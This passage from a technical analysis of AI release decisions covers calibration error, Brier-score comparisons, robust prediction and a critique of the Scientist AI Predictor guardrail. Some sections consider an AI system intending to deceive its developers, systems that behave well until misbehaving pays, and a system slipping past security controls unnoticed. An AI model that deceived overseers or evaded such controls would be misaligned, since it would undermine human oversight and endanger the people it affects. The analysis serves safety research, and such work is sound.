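A company with many similar systems could also release only some of them. Releasing 59% lowers the largest regret to about 0.012 per system, which is less than if it released all or none of them. But this doesn't help if a single harm would be catastrophic for everyone.

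### Average calibration error and a single threshold

A small calibration error wouldn't make the release decision safe, even if we could certify it for the whole target. Suppose a forecaster assigns a 0.001 probability of harm to 1% of systems and 0.20 to the rest. Harm occurs in 20% of the rest, as forecast, but in all of the systems assigned 0.001. The calibration error is only $0.01\times0.999\approx0.01$, yet if the company releases just the systems assigned 0.001, every system it releases causes harm.

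Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, propose a measure designed for thresholds. The *cutoff calibration error* is

$$\sup_{I}\;\Big|E\big[1\{p(X)\in I\}\,(Y-p(X))\big]\Big|,$$

where $I$ ranges over all intervals of forecasts. If it is at most $\delta$, then among questions with forecasts in $I$, the average forecast and the frequency of "yes" differ by at most $\delta$ divided by the share of questions in $I$. In the example, $\delta$ is about 0.01 and the released systems are 1% of the total, so the limit is about 1 and guarantees nothing. To guarantee that harm among the released systems exceeds the forecast by at most 0.005, $\delta$ would have to be 0.00005.

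The cutoff error is still an improvement on the smooth calibration error, which the Wasserstein transfer bound controls. In an example from Rossellini and colleagues, an event happens 75% of the time. A forecaster says slightly less than 75% whenever it will happen and slightly more whenever it won't. The smooth error is tiny, as in the earlier example with forecasts just above and below 50%. But someone who acts only on forecasts of at least 75% makes the wrong choice every time. The cutoff error is large here because an interval can contain one forecast and not the other, however close they are.

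They also prove a guarantee for decisions. Suppose a false alarm incurs a loss of $\tau$, a missed event incurs a loss of $1-\tau$, and the decision-maker acts when the forecast is at least $\tau$. The average loss then exceeds the lowest that any increasing transformation of the forecasts could achieve by at most twice the cutoff error. For the release decision, "acting" means withholding and $\tau=0.01$. A cutoff error of 0.01 therefore guarantees a loss within 0.02 of the best, which is no help because withholding everything already keeps the average loss to at most 0.01. Rare events again need a much smaller error than the usual standards suggest.

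The cutoff error can be estimated from resolved questions without the binning that the ordinary error generally needs. But Rossellini and colleagues prove only a loose guarantee for this estimate. With 95% probability, the estimate from $n$ resolved questions is within about $22.4/\sqrt n$ of the truth. Reducing that margin to 0.001 takes about 500 million questions. A sharper analysis might reduce the constant, but even a constant of 1 would require a million questions.

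For unresolved questions, the largest cutoff error is easier to compute than the largest ordinary error. Under smoothness, the ordinary error could require a linear program for every sign pattern, which is far too many for a forecaster who uses every whole percentage. The cutoff error requires only one for each interval and sign. That forecaster's 101 values form 5,151 intervals, so 10,302 programs are enough. In the running example, with forecasts of 5%, 40% and 90%, the upper bound without assumptions is 0.429 for the cutoff error and 0.451 for the ordinary error. The cutoff bound is lower because the worst case has forecasts too low in the first two bins and too high in the third, and errors in opposite directions offset each other within an interval.

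If the threshold is fixed in advance, only the interval of forecasts low enough for release matters. We can then bound the frequency of harm in that interval directly, without bounding calibration error.

### Settling a comparison without settling the levels

Some decisions depend only on which of two forecasters is more accurate. Suppose the first forecasts $p$ for a group of questions, the second forecasts a higher probability $q$, and the actual frequency of harm is $\mu$. The first forecaster's expected Brier score minus the second's is $(p-q)(p+q-2\mu)$, so the first is more accurate whenever $\mu$ is below the midpoint of the two forecasts. If the forecasts are 0.001 and 0.02, the midpoint is 0.0105. Knowing only that $\mu$ is between 0.0001 and 0.0099 is then enough to show that the first forecaster is more accurate, even though the highest possible frequency is 99 times the lowest.

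Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences*, turn this idea into a procedure for a hospital that wants to know whether a new model predicts its patients' survival better than the current one, but doesn't have those patients' outcomes yet. The procedure takes survival frequencies from another group of patients and allows the log-odds of survival to differ between the groups by at most $\gamma$ for patients with the same pair of predictions. This gives a range for each unknown frequency. Because the difference between the models' scores is linear in these frequencies, setting each one to the end of its range that favours the new model gives one end of an interval for the difference, and setting each to the end that favours the current model gives the other. The procedure supports a model if the whole interval, widened for sampling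 error, lies on one side of zero, and defers otherwise.

As we saw earlier, bounding a difference in Brier scores directly can be much tighter than bounding each score separately and subtracting the intervals. If $d$ is the width of the range of possible survival frequencies for a patient, the direct interval and the separate one have widths

$$2E_T\big[|q_1-q_0|\,d\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad E_T\big[(|1-2q_1|+|1-2q_0|)\,d\big],$$

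where $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the two models' predictions. The gain is greatest when the predictions are close together and far from one half, as they usually are for rare harms. With forecasts of 0.001 and 0.004, the separate interval is about 330 times as wide as the direct one.

Choi and colleagues tested the procedure on breast cancer and Wilms tumour, a childhood kidney cancer. In each of three applications, they split the data 100 times into a part for fitting the models and a part for the comparison. With $\gamma=0.2$, which lets the odds of survival change by a factor of up to 1.22, they found:

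| Source and target patients | Separate width divided by direct width (median) | Splits supporting the new model, direct | Splits supporting the new model, separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam, then a German study group | 1.8 | 30 | 1 |
| Earlier, then later Rotterdam patients | 2.0 | 11 | 0 |
| Third, then fourth Wilms tumour study | 13.0 | 8 | 0 |

The method deferred in most splits even in the third application, where it narrowed the interval most. The later outcomes never contradicted a supported direction, but this is weak evidence. Every estimate from those outcomes favoured the new model, so a rule that always picked the new model would not have been contradicted either.

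Their simulations cover the opposite case, in which the current model is better. With $\gamma=0.2$, the direct method supported the right model in 25% to 84% of runs, depending on the amount of data, while the separate method did so in 7% to 20%. The direct method supported the wrong model in at most one run in 1,000. However, its 95% intervals contained the true bounds in only 81% to 94% of runs, and coverage was worst when many outcomes were missing.

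The method is harder to apply to new kinds of question. It assumes that every pair of predictions in the target also occurs in the source, and the allowed shifts are small. At $\gamma=0.5$, an odds ratio of 1.65, it supported a model in only one of the 300 splits. The odds ratio of 10 in the release example corresponds to $\gamma=2.3$. Knowing which forecaster is better also doesn't tell us whether to release. If the threshold in the example above were 0.005 instead of 0.01, that decision would remain open even with the better forecaster.

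### Predicting when the effect of a change is unknown

One could train a forecaster to minimize its worst-case error instead of bounding the error of a given forecaster. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) analyzes this approach when the training data leave some effects undetermined.

Suppose that systems with long-term memory have caused more harm than others, but companies have also used them in riskier settings. The data then don't show how much of the difference is due to memory. If companies now add memory to every system, a predictor has to assume some effect. Let the true effect $b$ be anywhere from $-C$ to $C$, let $s$ be the size of the change, and let the predictor use an effect of $w$. Its largest squared error from the change is

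$$\max_{|b|\le C}(b-w)^2s^2=(C+|w|)^2s^2 .$$

This is smallest at $w=0$. For small changes, the observed association can still be worth using because it improves predictions on familiar cases. But Kostin and colleagues prove that in their linear model, once the change in a new direction is large enough, the best worst-case predictor gives that direction no weight, which they describe as abstaining from prediction in that direction.

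The predictor still reports a number that ignores memory, rather than withholding an answer. If memory could change the rate of harm by up to 20 percentage points either way, the true rate could be 20 points higher than the prediction. Squared error treats overestimates and underestimates alike, but a safety decision has to use the upper limit on the rate of harm. The limit $C$ is also an assumption, and without it the worst-case error in this model can be infinite.

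They tested the method on gene-expression data, predicting each of 28 genes from the three genes most correlated with it. The training data combined undisturbed cells with cells in which one of those three genes had been switched off. When the test cells had the same gene switched off, existing robust methods did best. As more of the test cells had a different gene switched off, those methods fell further behind the predictor trained for the partially identified worst case.

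### The Scientist AI Predictor and its guardrail

The Scientist AI proposal would make decisions like the company's depend on an AI system's estimate of harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed argument for it so far. The proposed *Predictor* would estimate the probability that a statement is true. Its training data would distinguish people's claims from facts they have directly measured or proved, and training would never reward it for the effects of its answers. Its estimates $Q$ are meant to approach a Bayesian posterior $P_n$, obtained by updating a broad prior over causal explanations of the world on $n$ observations.

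A *guardrail* would check each answer before release. Let $H$ be a harm that the designers want to avoid. The guardrail computes

$$\Delta=\max\big\{0,\;\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{release})-\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{withhold})\big\},$$

where $\operatorname{logit}$ is the logarithm of the odds, and withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$. The same test can apply to actions if there is a safe default action.

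Additive slack can be much larger than the probability of a rare harm. The guardrail avoids this problem because $\Delta$ is the logarithm of an odds ratio, but it limits only the relative increase in the odds of harm. With $\alpha=\log10$, it would allow an answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.0001 to 0.0009, and also one that raises it from 0.20 to 0.69. A company that wants to keep the probability of harm below 1% would need an absolute limit as well.

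Like the comparison of two models, the guardrail uses a difference, so errors that affect both terms equally cancel. If $Q$ underestimates the odds of harm by a factor of ten both with and without release, $\Delta$ is still correct. But if it underestimates the odds by that factor only with release, the true odds ratio is 10 when the estimated ratio is 1. The second error seems more likely for a new kind of system, because releasing it, unlike withholding it, puts the world in an unfamiliar state.

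Bengio and colleagues state their accuracy claims as absolute differences between $Q$ and $P_n$, but when a harm is rare, a small absolute error can greatly change the odds ratio. Suppose $Q$ gives a probability of harm of 0.001 both with and without release, and each estimate is within 0.0009 of the posterior. The posterior could then be 0.0019 with release and 0.0001 without, an odds ratio of about 19. The proposal limits this problem by replacing very small probabilities with a fixed minimum before computing log-odds, but this also hides any increase that stays below the minimum.

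Small increases can also compound. If each of 100 answers multiplies the odds of harm by 1.05, every answer passes a guardrail that allows a factor of 1.1, but together they multiply the odds by about 130. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that passing the guardrail on each answer doesn't make the whole deployment safe. They treat the safety of the posterior's own guarded deployment as a separate condition that designers must check or assume.

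Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that raises the log-odds of harm too much when deployed behind the guardrail. Among Predictors with similar training loss, let $R$ be the largest share that is dangerous before training, and let $C$ be the most that training can multiply such a share. The probability of a dangerous Predictor is then at most $C\,R$. They argue that both numbers should be small, since causing a large harm would take many coordinated errors, which training doesn't reward, but they concede that neither can be computed in practice.

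### What the proposal claims for unobservable statements

Some statements that matter for safety, such as "this system intends to deceive its developers", never resolve. Bengio and colleagues class intentions, thoughts and beliefs as *unobservable* variables and make only limited claims about them. Once the prior and the data are fixed, the posterior probability of any statement is a determinate number, even if nobody can ever check the statement. "The posterior probability of deception is below 0.01" is therefore mathematically true or false. If $Q$ is within $\delta$ of the posterior and its probability for deception is less than $0.01-\delta$, then the posterior is below 0.01.

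We can't tell from this whether the system intends to deceive anyone, or how often such systems do. If the posterior gives 0.003 to statements of this kind and 40% of them are true, a Predictor that outputs 0.003 has done exactly what the proposal requires. Even agreement with the posterior is guaranteed only for most queries. With enough computation, people will rarely ask a query on which $Q$ is confident and the posterior isn't. Bengio and colleagues compare the remaining cases to well-established scientific theories that failed when experiments tested them in new conditions. A question without precedent could easily be one of these cases.

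They say that safety in their theorem is relative to the posterior, not to the truth, and that the theorem doesn't settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. Their definition of a dangerous Predictor measures the increase in harm with the posterior $P_n$ itself, so if the posterior omits a hazard, a Predictor that lets the hazard through still counts as safe.

### Using a prior off the support

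A Bayesian can reply that the company has to decide anyway, and that bounds are a poor guide. A bound treats world B, in which harm follows every unsupported deployment, as no less credible than a world in which harm follows 3% of them, and hardly anyone believes that. Someone who thinks world B is very unlikely should be able to use that judgement, and a prior is the standard way to do so.

The alternatives to a prior also behave much like priors. In the release example, minimax regret leads to the same choice a Bayesian would make by giving probability one half to each end of the interval, and maximin leads to the choice of a Bayesian who is certain of the upper end. A company that uses either rule acts as if it held the corresponding odd belief, but doesn't have to defend it. If the company states an explicit prior, critics can at least dispute the numbers.

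The main objection, which we saw with worlds A and B, is that data don't correct the prior outside the support, so Bayesians who start out disagreeing there never come to agree.

Apply this to the system with a forecast of 0.001. Suppose there are two hypotheses, which fit all resolved questions equally well. Under the first, such systems cause harm 0.1% of the time. Under the second, every system of this new kind causes harm. If the second has probability $b$, the probability of harm is

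$$b+(1-b)\times0.001,$$

which is below 0.01 only if $b$ is below about 0.009. A Bayesian who gives the second hypothesis 0.5% releases the system, one who gives it 2% withholds it, and no number of resolved questions of the old kinds will bring them together. The prior weight $b$ works just like additive slack.

Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favours explanations with short descriptions, where each extra bit typically halves an explanation's weight. The second hypothesis needs an extra clause to say that new systems behave differently. If the clause takes seven bits, $b$ is about 0.0078 and the company releases the system. If it takes six, $b$ is about 0.015 and the company withholds it. The clause's length depends on the language used to write the explanations. Enough data would normally make a one-bit difference irrelevant, but here the data have no effect, so that difference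 changes the company's decision.

The best reply is that explanations link supported questions to unsupported ones. Bengio and colleagues assume that the mechanisms behind future events are already at work in past ones, as the laws of physics are. They also expect the explanations that dominate the posterior to use facts that account for many observations at once. Suppose that a system can cause harm only if it finds a flaw in its security controls and nobody notices within a day. In past deployments, 2% of systems found a flaw, and people failed to notice 5% of these events within a day. If the same mechanisms apply to the new system and are independent, the probability of harm is at most $0.02\times0.05=0.001$, even though nobody has seen this harm.

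This is better than treating the unsupported frequency as unconstrained, because evidence about the parts now counts as evidence about the whole. But without the independence assumption, the Fréchet upper bound is 2%, and the company would withhold the system. The new system might also find flaws more often than the old ones did. The same laws of physics will apply to it, but nobody can compute its behaviour from them, and the higher-level regularities that a Predictor would use instead may change. The hypotheses "systems behave well" and "systems behave well until they are capable enough to gain from misbehaving" can both explain every resolved case.

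Bengio and colleagues' other reply is to abstain when uncertainty is large. They also recommend conservative margins for approximation error, and they expect hazardous explanations to raise the estimated probability of harm, as the second hypothesis does here if $b$ is large enough. But an estimate of 0.001 looks the same whether it rests on thousands of similar cases or almost entirely on the prior. The guardrail would need a separate signal that a question is off the support, such as a classifier's score or the range of answers under several reasonable priors. If the answers ran from 0.002 to 0.04, the company would know that the decision depended on its prior rather than its data.

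### The cost of withholding

A guardrail that withholds answers to questions far from the resolved ones might withhold nearly every answer that matters. Bengio and colleagues measure danger as the increase in harm over a policy of always withholding, so a Predictor that never answers counts as perfectly safe. They note that this measure assumes withholding is the conservative option, and that cases where withholding carries its own risk need a separate analysis.

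If a company withholds 1,000 systems like the one in the example, each with a benefit worth 3% of a serious harm, it gives up benefits worth 30 harms. If the true frequency is 0.001, withholding prevents one harm, for a net loss of 29. If the frequency is 0.051, it prevents 51, for a net gain of 21. A company that always withholds never learns which case it is in, because the questions never resolve.

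Withholding an action can also be dangerous. Suppose attackers are exploiting a software flaw, and doing nothing leads to serious harm with probability 0.05. An AI system proposes a repair and forecasts a 0.001 probability of harm, with an interval from 0 to 0.051. A rule that withholds every unfamiliar action would leave the flaw open. Maximin also rejects the repair, because 0.051 is worse than 0.05. Minimax regret accepts it, because the repair can increase the probability of harm by at most 0.001 and might reduce it by 0.05. If the guardrail used the forecasts, it would also accept the repair, because the forecast probability of harm is 0.001 rather than 0.05.

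When the harms are limited and show up quickly, a staged release can be better than either extreme. The company releases one system at a time and stops at the first harm. If the frequency of harm is 0.051, it will stop after about 20 releases on average, having caused one harm. If 299 releases cause no harm, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the frequency is below 1%, provided that later releases are like the earlier ones. Each release also resolves a question that resembles the one about the next system. This doesn't work for harms that take years to appear, or for harms so large that even one is unacceptable.
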